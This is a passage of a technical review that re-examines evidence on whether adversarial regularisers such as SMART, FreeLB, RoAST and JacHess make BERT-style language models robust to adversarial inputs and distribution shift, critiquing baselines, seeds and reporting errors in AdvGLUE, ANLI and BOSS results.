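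The same models' ordinary GLUE scores did not predict this. On GLUE's development sets, SMART raised accuracy on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI by 0.6 to 1.0 points and lowered it on QQP by 0.8. On AdvGLUE, it lowered accuracy on the first three tasks and raised it on QQP. RTE was the only task on which SMART raised accuracy on both benchmarks.

QQP is the other apparent success, but the gain starts from a very low base. SMART's accuracy is 64.2%, lower than the 70.4% a program would get by always answering "not equivalent", which is correct for 297 of the 422 test pairs. SMART's F1 score of 44.3 is also lower than the 45.7 a program would get by always answering "equivalent".

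### Is the RTE gain real?

The gain is too large to come from the choice of test examples. If the two scores were from independent samples of 304 examples, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.454 \times 0.546}{304} + \frac{0.704 \times 0.296}{304}} \approx 0.076$$

or 7.6 points. Counting only the roughly 250 original sentence pairs raises the margin to 8.4 points, still a third of the gain. By the same calculation, the loss on SST-2 is about twice its margin of 3.7 points, so it isn't sampling noise either. The changes on QQP and on MNLI's same-genre half are each close to their margins.

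This margin accounts for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs. The 2021 table compares one trained RoBERTa with one trained SMART model, and either could have scored differently with another random seed. The comparison can therefore establish that those two models differ, but not that SMART caused the difference.

The two models were also tuned unequally. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained RoBERTa with one fixed set of settings, but for SMART they searched over settings and reported the best result from all the models they trained. The best of many models will usually beat a single attempt, even if the method has no effect. Reporting a best run is common in this field, and Aghajanyan and colleagues did so for R3F "to be comparable with other benchmarks".

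SMART and ordinary RoBERTa may also have started RTE training from different models. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which introduces a family of compact encoders, begins RTE training from a model already trained on MNLI. AdvGLUE's training notes don't mention the starting point for RTE. If SMART began from an MNLI model and ordinary RoBERTa didn't, some of the 25 points would come from the extra data.

Some of the gains may also come from answering "not entailment" more often. Always giving that answer scores 59.5% on this test, 14 points above ordinary RoBERTa, so giving it more often could in principle explain more than half of SMART's gain. It can't explain all of it, because SMART's 70.4% is 11 points above this baseline. It could explain nearly all of FreeLB's gain, because FreeLB's 62.2% is only eight answers above the baseline.

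### FreeLB and InfoBERT

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe both SMART and FreeLB as particularly helpful for RoBERTa. This overstates the benefit of FreeLB, which raised the average score by only 0.3 points. Scores rose on RTE, QNLI and SST-2 but fell heavily on QQP and MNLI. On MNLI's two halves together, FreeLB got 29.2% right, below the 37.9% that always answering "entailment" would have scored. Over all 4,978 examples, FreeLB had 151 fewer correct answers than ordinary RoBERTa.

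InfoBERT lowered the average AdvGLUE score by 4.2 points, with losses on SST-2, RTE and QQP and small gains elsewhere. Its RTE model scored only 74.0% on the ordinary development set, against 86.6% for plain RoBERTa, so that training run seems to have gone badly. The AdvGLUE score is therefore weak evidence against InfoBERT as a method, though the researchers did try several settings.

The results for SMART and FreeLB agree on RTE and MNLI but differ on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. Each was run only once, so we can't tell which of these differences would appear again in further runs.

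### SMART on BERT, and which BERT

SMART also appears to hurt BERT, whose average fell from 33.7 to 30.3. Accuracy was lower on all five tasks, by 7.8 points on SST-2 and 5.2 on QNLI.

The plain model in this comparison is BERT-large, but Wang, Xu and colleagues don't state the size of the BERT they trained with SMART. It was probably the much smaller BERT-base, because Jiang, He and colleagues, who created SMART, used "BERT" to mean BERT-base unless they said otherwise. The ordinary MNLI scores are also consistent with this. The SMART model scored 84.7%, exactly what Pereira and colleagues later got from BERT-base with SMART, while the plain BERT-large scored 85.8%. If the sizes did differ, the 3.4-point fall combines the effects of SMART and a smaller model, which can't be separated.

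### Which attacks does SMART resist?

The AdvGLUE results are also broken down by type of attack. In the table, the first column of figures is ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy in percent, and the others are changes in percentage points. Where an attack covers several tasks, the figure is the average across those tasks.

| Type of change | Ordinary | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 56.5 | +6.4 | −4.6 | −1.1 |
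| Typos | 57.2 | +0.8 | −4.0 | −1.4 |
| Substitutes from a language model | 60.5 | +4.6 | −7.6 | −1.5 |
| Substitutes from a dictionary of meanings | 49.8 | +12.8 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| Combined word changes | 55.9 | +5.5 | −3.7 | −0.4 |
| Rephrased sentences | 50.5 | +4.8 | +0.3 | −5.9 |
| Irrelevant additions | 41.9 | −1.8 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| Templates on negation and time | 37.8 | +1.5 | +29.1 | −3.5 |
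| Templates on numbers | 28.4 | 0.0 | −4.6 | +13.9 |
| ANLI | 16.6 | −1.0 | +12.4 | −2.1 |
| Misleading answers to questions | 35.1 | −3.5 | +29.8 | +8.8 |

SMART seems to help with most word changes and with rephrasing, but hardly at all with irrelevant additions or human-written examples. This pattern is plausible for a method that smooths the model around each word's embedding.

But RTE distorts this table too, because it contributes to the first seven rows and to none of the last four. It is one of five tasks in each word-level row, so a 25-point gain on RTE that was the same for every attack would add 5 points to each of those rows. SMART's average gain over the five rows is 6.0 points, so most of its apparent protection against word changes could come from RTE. Under the same assumption, SMART shows no gain on rephrasing outside RTE, and irrelevant additions show a loss of about 11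 points on the other three tasks.

The actual spread is unknown, and some cells contain very few examples. The QQP part of the language-model row has 17, so one answer there changes the row's score by more than a point. SMART's loss in the last row is two answers out of 57.

FreeLB shows almost the opposite pattern, with losses on word changes and very large gains on three of the four human-written types. The results in the last row may be misleading, because its examples pair a question with a sentence that looks like an answer but isn't one. The correct label is always "no", so a model biased towards "no" scores well without being any better at telling whether a sentence answers the question.

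Question answering offers a cleaner test of resistance to distraction, because the model has to pick the answer out of a passage. In Adversarial SQuAD, the passage contains an extra sentence that resembles an answer. In the InfoBERT paper, Wang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on ordinary questions only. On the harder version of the test, the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the right answer, was 72.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, 76.3 with FreeLB, 75.5 with ALUM and 78.5 with InfoBERT. The reported F1 scores on ordinary questions were within 0.3 points of each other. So some regularisers help against distracting text, at least in this task. They did not test SMART.

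### Later runs with five seeds

Two later papers repeated parts of the AdvGLUE experiment with five training runs per method. *ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned both sizes of RoBERTa and, for every baseline, either searched over settings or took them from the official code. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ran FreeLB on BERT-base. Both used AdvGLUE's public development sets, which are small, with 81 examples for RTE and 78 for QQP. The table shows their results and those of 2021 as changes in accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning. MNLI here means the same-genre half, which *ROSE* left out.

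| Method and model | Runs | SST-2 | RTE | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, RoBERTa-large (2021) | 1 | −7.6 | +25.0 | −0.3 | +7.1 | −5.2 |
| SMART, RoBERTa-large | 5 | +3.0 | +7.4 | −2.3 | +10.3 | – |
| SMART, RoBERTa-base | 5 | +11.9 | −3.7 | +6.9 | +27.1 | – |
| FreeLB, RoBERTa-large (2021) | 1 | +3.2 | +16.8 | +9.8 | −14.9 | −19.2 |
| FreeLB, RoBERTa-large | 5 | +3.2 | +5.2 | −1.1 | +7.6 | – |
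| FreeLB, RoBERTa-base | 5 | +11.8 | +4.0 | +8.8 | +24.6 | – |
| FreeLB, BERT-base | 5 | −0.7 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

These results are more favourable to the regularisers than the 2021 ones, and depend much less on RTE. For RoBERTa-large, SMART's average gain across the four tasks was 4.6 points, and 3.7 without RTE. For RoBERTa-base, it was 10.5 points, and 15.3 without RTE.

SMART's RTE gain shrinks from 25 points to 7 with a model of the same size, and becomes a loss with the smaller model. Even the 7-point gain is uncertain, because the *ROSE* results give ordinary fine-tuning and Child-Tuning identical RTE scores to two decimal places on both the ordinary and the adversarial data, which may be a copying error. FreeLB's RTE gain is more dependable because it is positive in all four experiments, and is 4 to 5 points in the three with repeated runs.

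SMART improved QQP accuracy in all three experiments but never matched the score from always giving the same answer. On the development set, always answering "not equivalent" scores 59.0%, while SMART scored 50.9% with the large model and 46.6% with the base model. The 2021 drop in SST-2 accuracy did not recur.

More evidence would help most on MNLI. The only evidence for SMART's loss there is the 2021 run. FreeLB lost 19 points in the same year, but in Wu and colleagues' five runs it slightly improved BERT-base on both halves. The models differ, but a loss that large looks more like a failed run than a general property of the method.

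RTE accuracy also changes a lot without any regulariser. Wu and colleagues gave one BERT-base model 100,000 extra steps of ordinary pretraining as a control. Its RTE accuracy rose from 37.0% to 45.9%, a bigger gain than FreeLB's, while its average over all tasks rose by only a point.

The *ROSE* experiments also suggest that searching for the worst shift improves robustness to attack. On ordinary GLUE data, R-Drop, which compares two dropout passes instead of searching, worked about as well as SMART. Under attack, RoBERTa-large averaged 55.2% over the four tasks with R-Drop, compared with 55.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 59.2% for FreeLB and 60.0% for SMART. With RoBERTa-base, R-Drop raised the average by about 7 points, compared with 10.5 for SMART and 12.3 for FreeLB.

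ROSE uses the two dropout passes differently. At each step it finds the weights that contribute most to the disagreement between the passes and updates only the others, which are more stable. A second version freezes weights whose latest gradient deviates from their recent ones. Combining the two versions gave an average of 64.3% on RoBERTa-large, the best result in the comparison and 8.8 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to its settings, which took a lot of computation to find.

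### SMART on ANLI

Unlike AdvGLUE, ANLI has its own adversarial training data, so a model can train on the kind of example it will be tested on. Jiang, He and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with SMART both on ANLI alone and on ANLI combined with SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. They took the scores for ordinary fine-tuning from Nie and colleagues. All figures are test accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Overall |
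|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 |
| Combined | SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| ANLI alone | Ordinary | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 51.9 |
| ANLI alone | SMART | 72.4 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 56.9 |

The text of the SMART paper gives the gain on combined data as 7.4 points, but the table gives 3.4, and even that is probably too high. The three test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 examples. Weighting the rounds by size reproduces every overall score here except the first, which should be 55.0. That would reduce the gain to 2.1 points. Development scores support the lower figure. SMART scored 57.1% on the development data, and Wang, Wang and colleagues' InfoBERT paper reports 55.5% for ordinary RoBERTa.

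For ANLI alone, the text reports a difference of 5.2 points, but this compares SMART's development score with the ordinary model's test score. When both are scored on test data, the difference is 5.0 points.

With combined data, nearly all of SMART's gain is in round 3. The 1.4-point fall in round 1 and the 0.9-point rise in round 2 are both well within sampling error. With ANLI alone, SMART gains 1.1, 7.0 and 6.5 points in rounds 1, 2 and 3.

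The extra training data improved ordinary RoBERTa by about 3 points and SMART by 0.2. SMART therefore seems to give much the same benefit as the extra data, which would fit its purpose of limiting overfitting.

Adversarial training examples help more than either FreeLB or InfoBERT. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only SNLI and MNLI, it scored 33.2% on ANLI, about chance. FreeLB raised the score to 34.4% and InfoBERT to 36.2%. Adding the ANLI and FEVER training sets raised it by about 22 points.

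### A better pretrained model helps more

Changing the pretrained model also helped more than any of these regularisers. DeBERTa-large with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 60.9 on AdvGLUE in 2021, compared with 53.7 for RoBERTa with SMART. The two models are similar in size.

RTE also inflates DeBERTa's lead over ordinary RoBERTa. DeBERTa scored 78.9% on RTE, 34 points above ordinary RoBERTa. Without RTE, DeBERTa still led by 4.9 points, averaging 56.3 to ordinary RoBERTa's 51.4, whereas RoBERTa with SMART fell behind ordinary RoBERTa. DeBERTa also beat both ordinary RoBERTa and RoBERTa with SMART on all eleven types of attack. On numbers, for example, it scored 52.1% and they both scored 28.4%. Its one weak task was SST-2, where it scored 57.9%, slightly below ordinary RoBERTa.

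The gap on ANLI is wider. Wu and colleagues trained plain DeBERTa-large on ANLI and MNLI, and over five runs it averaged 77.8%, 66.2% and 60.4% on the three rounds. Its mean was 68.1%, against 57.5% for RoBERTa with SMART. Both gaps are this large partly because the examples in AdvGLUE and the last two rounds of ANLI were selected for being ones that RoBERTa models got wrong. DeBERTa led SMART by 5.4 points in round 1, which targeted BERT, and by 16.4 and 10.1 points in rounds 2 and 3.

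Regularisation can still help when the base model is better. Wu and colleagues' own method, CreAT, searches for the shift that most disturbs both the model's internal vectors and its prediction. They used it to pretrain DeBERTa further, then fine-tuned the model as usual. The mean on ANLI rose from 68.1% to 69.3%, and the average on AdvGLUE rose from 60.9 to 62.5. This time RTE reduced the AdvGLUE gain, which was 3.8 points without it. RTE fell by 7 points and MNLI by 1 to 2, while accuracy on SST-2, QNLI and QQP rose by 4 to 7.

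*IM-BERT* (2025) is one of the few recent papers to report AdvGLUE results for small models. It treats BERT's layers as steps in solving an equation and computes each step with an implicit method, which is more stable than the usual explicit one. It averaged 5.4 points more than a comparison version with explicit steps. Its RoBERTa version gained least on RTE and MNLI, which the paper attributes to those tasks depending more on reasoning. RTE is therefore among the weakest results for both CreAT and IM-BERT, although SMART had its greatest success on that task.

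BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa remain the usual models for testing defences, and *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) uses all three in a new benchmark for that reason. The leaderboard on the AdvGLUE website lists no entries after July 2022, when one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences scored 65.5. The test set and its labels have been public since January 2024. Later models may have been pretrained on the answers, so a higher score from one of them would not be clear evidence of robustness.

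## Do gains against adversarial inputs carry over to distribution shift?

Smoothness methods train a model to be stable when its input changes slightly. This should also help with text from a new source. If every new text is close to some text of the kind the model trained on, and the model's loss hardly changes over that distance, its loss on the new text must also be low. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) proves a formal version of this argument.

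### The theorem

Yi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a new source $P$ is from the training source $P_0$. It is based on pairing each text from one source with a text from the other so that the pairs are as close as possible. In the strictest version, $W_\infty$, the distance between the sources is the largest distance within any pair. The distance between two texts is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in their embeddings.

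Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's loss on a text with embeddings $x$. Then

$$\max_{P:\; W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[\ell(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r} \ell(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The left side is the worst average loss on any source within distance $r$, and the right side is the average loss when an adversary moves each text's embeddings by up to $r$. Within that distance, distribution shift and adversarial perturbation are the same problem.

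A real model trains on $n$ sampled texts $x_i$, so the theorem adds a term for sampling error. Suppose that the worst shift of up to $2r$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, averaged over the training texts. Then, with probability at least $1-\theta$,

$$\left|\max_{P:\; W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[\ell(x)] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i)\right| \;\le\; \epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

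Here $d$ is the number of values in a text's embeddings, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two texts, this time measured by summing the differences over all the values. If the training loss is 0.10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the average loss on any source within distance $r$ is at most 0.15 plus the square-root term.

### Is text from a new source close enough?

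In their BERT experiments, Yi and colleagues let each number in the embeddings move by at most 0.001, or let the whole text move by a straight-line distance of at most 1.0. Before pretraining, BERT's weights are random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the vectors of two different words typically differ by about 0.028 in each of their 768 numbers, which is 28 times the first limit. The straight-line distance between the two vectors is about 0.78, so the second limit allows roughly one changed word. Two 19-word sentences with no words in common would be about 3.4 apart. Pretraining changes these vectors, so the exact figures will differ, but the change from one review to another is clearly much larger than these limits allow.

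One of their tests trains a model on SST-2's film-review sentences and evaluates it on IMDb's full reviews. The two kinds of text are close in meaning, but Yuan and colleagues count an average of 19 words per sentence in SST-2 and about 230 per review in IMDb. The similarity in meaning makes this shift easy for a model, but the theorem's distance doesn't measure that similarity.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can't cover distant sources. Their example is a model trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, where most pixels differ. Most new text is also too distant by that standard.

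The square-root term is also a problem. With $r = 0.001$, a text of 30 word pieces, and $D = 1$ (far too small for real text), the exponent is about two million and the numerator has over nine million digits, while SST-2 has 67,000 training examples. Since the loss can't exceed $M$ anyway, the bound gives no information at this scale. The theorem also covers only shifts in the input, so it doesn't help when the same words should get a different label.

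### Adversarial training on BERT

Adversarial training helped in the experiments, though the theorem can't explain why. Yi and colleagues trained BERT-base to predict the correct label at shifted points, using three search steps. The first four rows of the table show accuracy in percent, and the rest show STS-B scores, which are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Straight-line limit | Per-number limit |
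|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| MNLI, telephone calls | MNLI, letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| MNLI, telephone calls | MNLI, face-to-face talk | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Image captions | Video captions | 89.5 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| Video captions | Image captions | 84.1 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Headlines | News sentences | 62.1 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
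| News sentences | Headlines | 75.6 | 75.3 | 76.1 |

Adversarial training scored higher in 13 of the 16 comparisons, usually by one or two points. Each figure is a single score with no measure of variation across repeated runs, so the small differences may be noise, but their direction is fairly consistent.

Yi and colleagues also cite smaller gaps between ID and OOD scores as support, but this is weaker evidence. For the model trained on video captions, the per-number version narrowed the gap from 14.4 points to 13.5 because the ID score fell by 1.9 points and the OOD score by only 1.0.

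The theorem's assumption suits some image data better, because random noise changes each pixel only a little. On small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 73.8%. The benefit depended on the kind of shift, however, and accuracy on images with altered contrast fell from 36.8% to 16.1%.

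### Five methods on harder shifts

Yuan and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion on BOSS's deliberately difficult shifts. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with five methods:

- FreeLB, which trains on the correct label at adversarially shifted points.
- Label smoothing, which trains the model towards less than full confidence in the correct label.
- Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right.
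- EDA, which adds copies of the training texts with random word edits.
- An ensemble method designed to steer the model away from known shortcuts.

Each score in the table is an average over the task's three OOD datasets. The last two tasks use F1, and EDA and the ensemble method don't apply to them.

| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | Label smoothing | Focal loss | EDA | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
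| Sentiment | 57.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 53.4 |
| Toxic comments | 63.4 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 57.8 |
| NLI | 45.5 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 46.4 | 42.4 | 23.6 |
| Finding names | 54.2 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 52.3 | – | – |
| Question answering | 50.8 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 | – | – |
| All five | 54.3 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 53.8 | – | – |

FreeLB did best, with an average gain of 0.9 points, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning on only 9 of the 15 datasets. A method with no effect would win on at least 9 of them about 30% of the time.

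FreeLB's largest gain was 6.1 points on AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by running automatic attacks on online comments. On the other two toxicity datasets, which come from new sources, it lost 1.6 and 0.9 points. One would expect this pattern if resistance to attack didn't carry over to distribution shift. But the pattern is uncertain, because the paper gives two scores for ordinary fine-tuning on AdvCivil, 57.5% and 50.7%, and they differ by more than FreeLB's gain.

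The comparison has other problems. Yuan and colleagues say they applied the methods to T5-base, yet the ordinary model's sentiment scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for T5-large. If the baseline was the larger model, the test was unfair to all five methods. EDA's toxicity scores match those of ordinary fine-tuning to two decimal places on every dataset, and the ensemble method scores 17.79% on two different NLI datasets. Both look like copying errors. So BOSS gives good reason to doubt that these methods bring large gains, but it can't rule out a gain of a point or two.

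### RoAST: both kinds of robustness in one model

It is easier to see whether the two kinds of robustness go together when the same models take both kinds of test. Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *ROAST*, ran such a comparison to evaluate a method of their own, which combines adversarial perturbation with selective updates to the weights:

1. Shift the embeddings by one gradient step in the direction that raises the task loss.
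2. Add up the task loss on the original text, the task loss on the shifted text, and a penalty on disagreement between the two predictions. The penalty is the same symmetrised KL divergence that SMART uses.
3. Score each weight's importance to the task by summing its squared gradients over a pass through the data.
4. In the next pass, choose at random which weights to update, giving important ones a better chance.

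The fourth step is meant to stop adversarial training from moving the model too far from its pretrained state. In one version, when a weight is chosen for an update, the method divides its gradient by the weight's chance of being chosen. A weight with a 25% chance moves four times as far when chosen, so its average update stays the same.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and on MNLI, with three runs each. They measured accuracy under distribution shift on five other sentiment datasets and seven other entailment datasets. Their adversarial tests included AdvGLUE, human-written examples, and sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT and RoBERTa. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 80% of them are right, the error for that group is 10 points. The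 anomaly score measures how well the model's confidence separates ordinary inputs from unrelated text, and a score of 100 means perfect separation.

| Measure | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, RoAST | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, RoAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 96.29 | 96.87 | 89.97 | 90.64 |
| Shifted accuracy | 91.79 | 92.38 | 64.31 | 63.95 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 66.30 | 72.57 | 48.60 | 51.33 |
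| Calibration error (lower is better) | 7.11 | 5.45 | 12.64 | 11.02 |
| Anomaly detection | 86.72 | 90.37 | 92.09 | 93.25 |

The paper's main results are average relative improvements of 18.39% for sentiment and 7.63% for entailment. Each figure is the share of the remaining room for improvement that RoAST gained, averaged over the five measures. Calibration and anomaly detection account for more than half of the total for sentiment and about 70% for entailment. Distribution shift contributes least in both cases. RoAST gained 0.6 points on shifted sentiment data and lost 0.4 points on shifted entailment data, a loss smaller than the spread between runs.

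The other methods in the comparison show the same split. The table gives changes from ordinary fine-tuning in percentage points.

| Method | Sentiment, shifted | Sentiment, adversarial | Entailment, shifted | Entailment, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | −0.3 | +3.8 | −1.0 | +3.7 |
| FreeLB | +0.2 | +3.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| R3F | 0.0 | +2.8 | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| Random word dropping | −1.8 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +3.9 |
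| Penalty for leaving pretrained weights | +0.4 | +4.6 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| New layer first, then all weights | +0.1 | +6.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| RoAST | +0.6 | +6.3 | −0.4 | +2.7 |

SMART improved adversarial accuracy by nearly 4 points on both tasks but lowered accuracy under distribution shift on both. Across all 14 methods that Kim and colleagues tested, including ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.55 for entailment and about zero for sentiment. With so few methods, the negative correlation is barely distinguishable from zero, but neither task shows any sign of the positive relationship that the theorem would suggest.

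Part of the adversarial gain on the TextFooler examples may again come from making different mistakes from ordinary BERT and RoBERTa, rather than fewer mistakes. There is less room for this effect on the shifted datasets.

The sentiment ablation tests RoAST's two components separately. Adversarial perturbation alone raised adversarial accuracy by 3.6 points and left accuracy under distribution shift unchanged. A simpler form of selective updating alone, with a fixed cut-off for importance, raised adversarial accuracy by 4.0 points and accuracy under shift by 0.2. The full method raised them by 6.3 and 0.6 points, respectively. So the small gain under shift seems to depend on preserving pretrained knowledge. Training the new layer first, which involves no perturbation, nearly matched RoAST's adversarial gain on sentiment.

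### Label smoothing in and out of domain

Label smoothing changes only the training target. With $K$ labels and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target becomes

$$y^{LS} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, set $\alpha$ at 0.45. For a two-label task, the model then aims for a probability of 0.775 on the correct label instead of 1.

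They attacked BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, with three methods. TextFooler and BAE only query the model, while SemAttack also uses its gradients. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy and attack success rates in percent, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with label smoothing. An arrow in the first column means that BERT was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

| Data | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
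|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.0 / 92.1 | 96.4 / 88.9 | 57.1 / 53.4 | 86.4 / 54.1 |
| SNLI | 89.6 / 89.2 | 96.5 / 96.2 | 75.0 / 74.8 | 99.1 / 91.9 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 92.5 / 92.4 | 99.6 / 98.3 | 63.7 / 60.7 | 95.8 / 68.2 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 73.4 / 72.1 | 94.8 / 92.8 | 82.6 / 80.7 | 99.7 / 98.8 |

Yang, Dan and colleagues found that label smoothing made models somewhat harder to attack on text from a new source, though the benefit was usually smaller than on familiar text. They conclude that label smoothing makes models more robust even under domain shift, but it didn't make them more accurate on the new text. When models trained on SNLI were tested on MNLI, label smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points for BERT and 3.3 for DistilBERT. Similarly, in BOSS it lowered average out-of-distribution performance by 0.2 points.

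Even the improvement under attack can be small in absolute terms. On MNLI, TextFooler succeeded less often, but BERT's accuracy under attack rose only from 3.8% to 5.2%. Nearly all the large gains are against SemAttack. Label smoothing may work partly by making gradients less useful to an attacker, which would give little protection against attacks that don't need them.

The smoothed models were also less confident when an attack succeeded. On SST-2, BERT's average confidence in the wrong answers that TextFooler caused fell from 78% to 64% with smoothing. This doesn't by itself show better calibration, because a model that is right 92% of the time but is trained toward 77.5% confidence could be underconfident on ordinary text.

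### JacHess smooths the internal layers

Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, report clearer gains under shift. Their method, JacHess, penalises the derivatives of the model's internal vectors with respect to the input embeddings. The first derivatives form the Jacobian matrix $J$, which describes how fast each layer's output changes. The second derivatives form Hessian matrices $H$, which describe how sharply that rate of change itself varies. The penalty is

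$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\lambda_1^{(k)}\,\|J^{(k)}\|_F + \lambda_2^{(k)}\sum_{j\in S^{(k)}}\|H_j^{(k)}\|_F\Big)$$

for a model with $K$ layers, where the $\lambda$s are weights and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. SMART searches for the one direction that most changes the final prediction. JacHess instead reduces sensitivity in all directions, at every layer.

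These matrices are too large to compute in full. JacHess estimates the Jacobian's norm by multiplying the Jacobian by random vectors $v$, because the average of $\|v^{\top}J\|^2$ equals $\|J\|_F^2$, and it estimates the Hessians in a similar way. For the Hessians, it also samples only some of each layer's output dimensions, $S^{(k)}$. Sampling ten dimensions worked about as well as sampling twenty, while sampling fifty lowered accuracy.

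Because the penalty needs no labels, JacHess can alternate between ordinary fine-tuning on labelled text and smoothing on unlabelled text. Jukić and Šnajder estimate that training takes about 1.2 times as long with 10,000 labelled texts and 1,000 unlabelled ones. This raised BERT's average GLUE score on clean text from 75.2 to 78.3. The gain was larger on damaged text. When they replaced 20% of the word pieces with a marker for unknown words, BERT's score rose from 67.1 to 72.9.

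The domain-shift tests covered only OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, both much larger than a small model. The unlabelled text came from the training source, so it did not expose the models to the new source. Scores are in percent.

| Trained on → tested on | OPT, ordinary | OPT, JacHess | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 83.2 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 78.9 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
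| RTE → QNLI | 74.2 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 79.6 |
| QNLI → RTE | 79.4 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| MRPC → QQP | 69.3 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 78.7 |
| QQP → MRPC | 76.4 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 86.1 |

JacHess improved every score, by 3.6 points on average for OPT and 3.4 for Llama 2. Much of this looks like a general gain in accuracy. For example, Llama 2 trained on SST-2 improved by 1.6 points on SST-2 and 1.4 on IMDb. The main exception is the model trained on QQP, which gained 1.9 points on QQP and 7.1 on MRPC.

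JacHess also improved calibration, reducing the average calibration error from 4.2 to 3.5 points for BERT and from 3.4 to 1.7 for Llama 2. These figures come from ordinary GLUE development data, so they don't measure calibration under shift. RoAST's calibration figures are more useful here because they are averages over in-distribution, shifted and adversarial data.

### Why the results under shift differ

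The results of Yi and colleagues and of BOSS differ less than their conclusions do. When the new source was SST's film-review sentences, adversarial training improved scores by 1.1 to 1.5 points in Yi's experiment, and FreeLB improved them by 1.5 in BOSS. But BOSS also includes tweets, where FreeLB lowered scores by 2.0 points, and Yi's tests include nothing comparable. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of datasets.

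For entailment, the gain also depends on the baseline. Yi and colleagues trained BERT-base on one genre of MNLI and tested it on other genres. Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on seven separate datasets, where FreeLB's gain was 0.6 points. Adversarial training probably adds less when the model is stronger and the training data is more varied.

JacHess had more room for improvement because Jukić and Šnajder capped the larger training sets at 10,000 examples. Their ordinary BERT scored 70.0% on MNLI, while BERT-base trained on the full set scores about 84%. They also didn't compare JacHess with SMART or FreeLB, so its larger gains could come from the method, the unlabelled text, the bigger models or the smaller training sets.

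Tuning could also hide a real benefit. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation data, and the settings that work best on familiar text may not work best on text from a new source. In Yi and colleagues' image experiments, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose and then fell as the perturbation grew larger.

### Direct measurements of the correlation

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, directly measured the relationship between the two kinds of robustness in prompted models. They used one method that has the model find and repair suspicious parts of the input, and another that has it rewrite the input to resemble given examples. They tested both on two adversarial benchmarks and two OOD datasets, one of product reviews and one of medical diagnoses. The relationship was neutral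 for LLaMA2-7B, negative for LLaMA2-13B and positive for Mixtral 8x7B.

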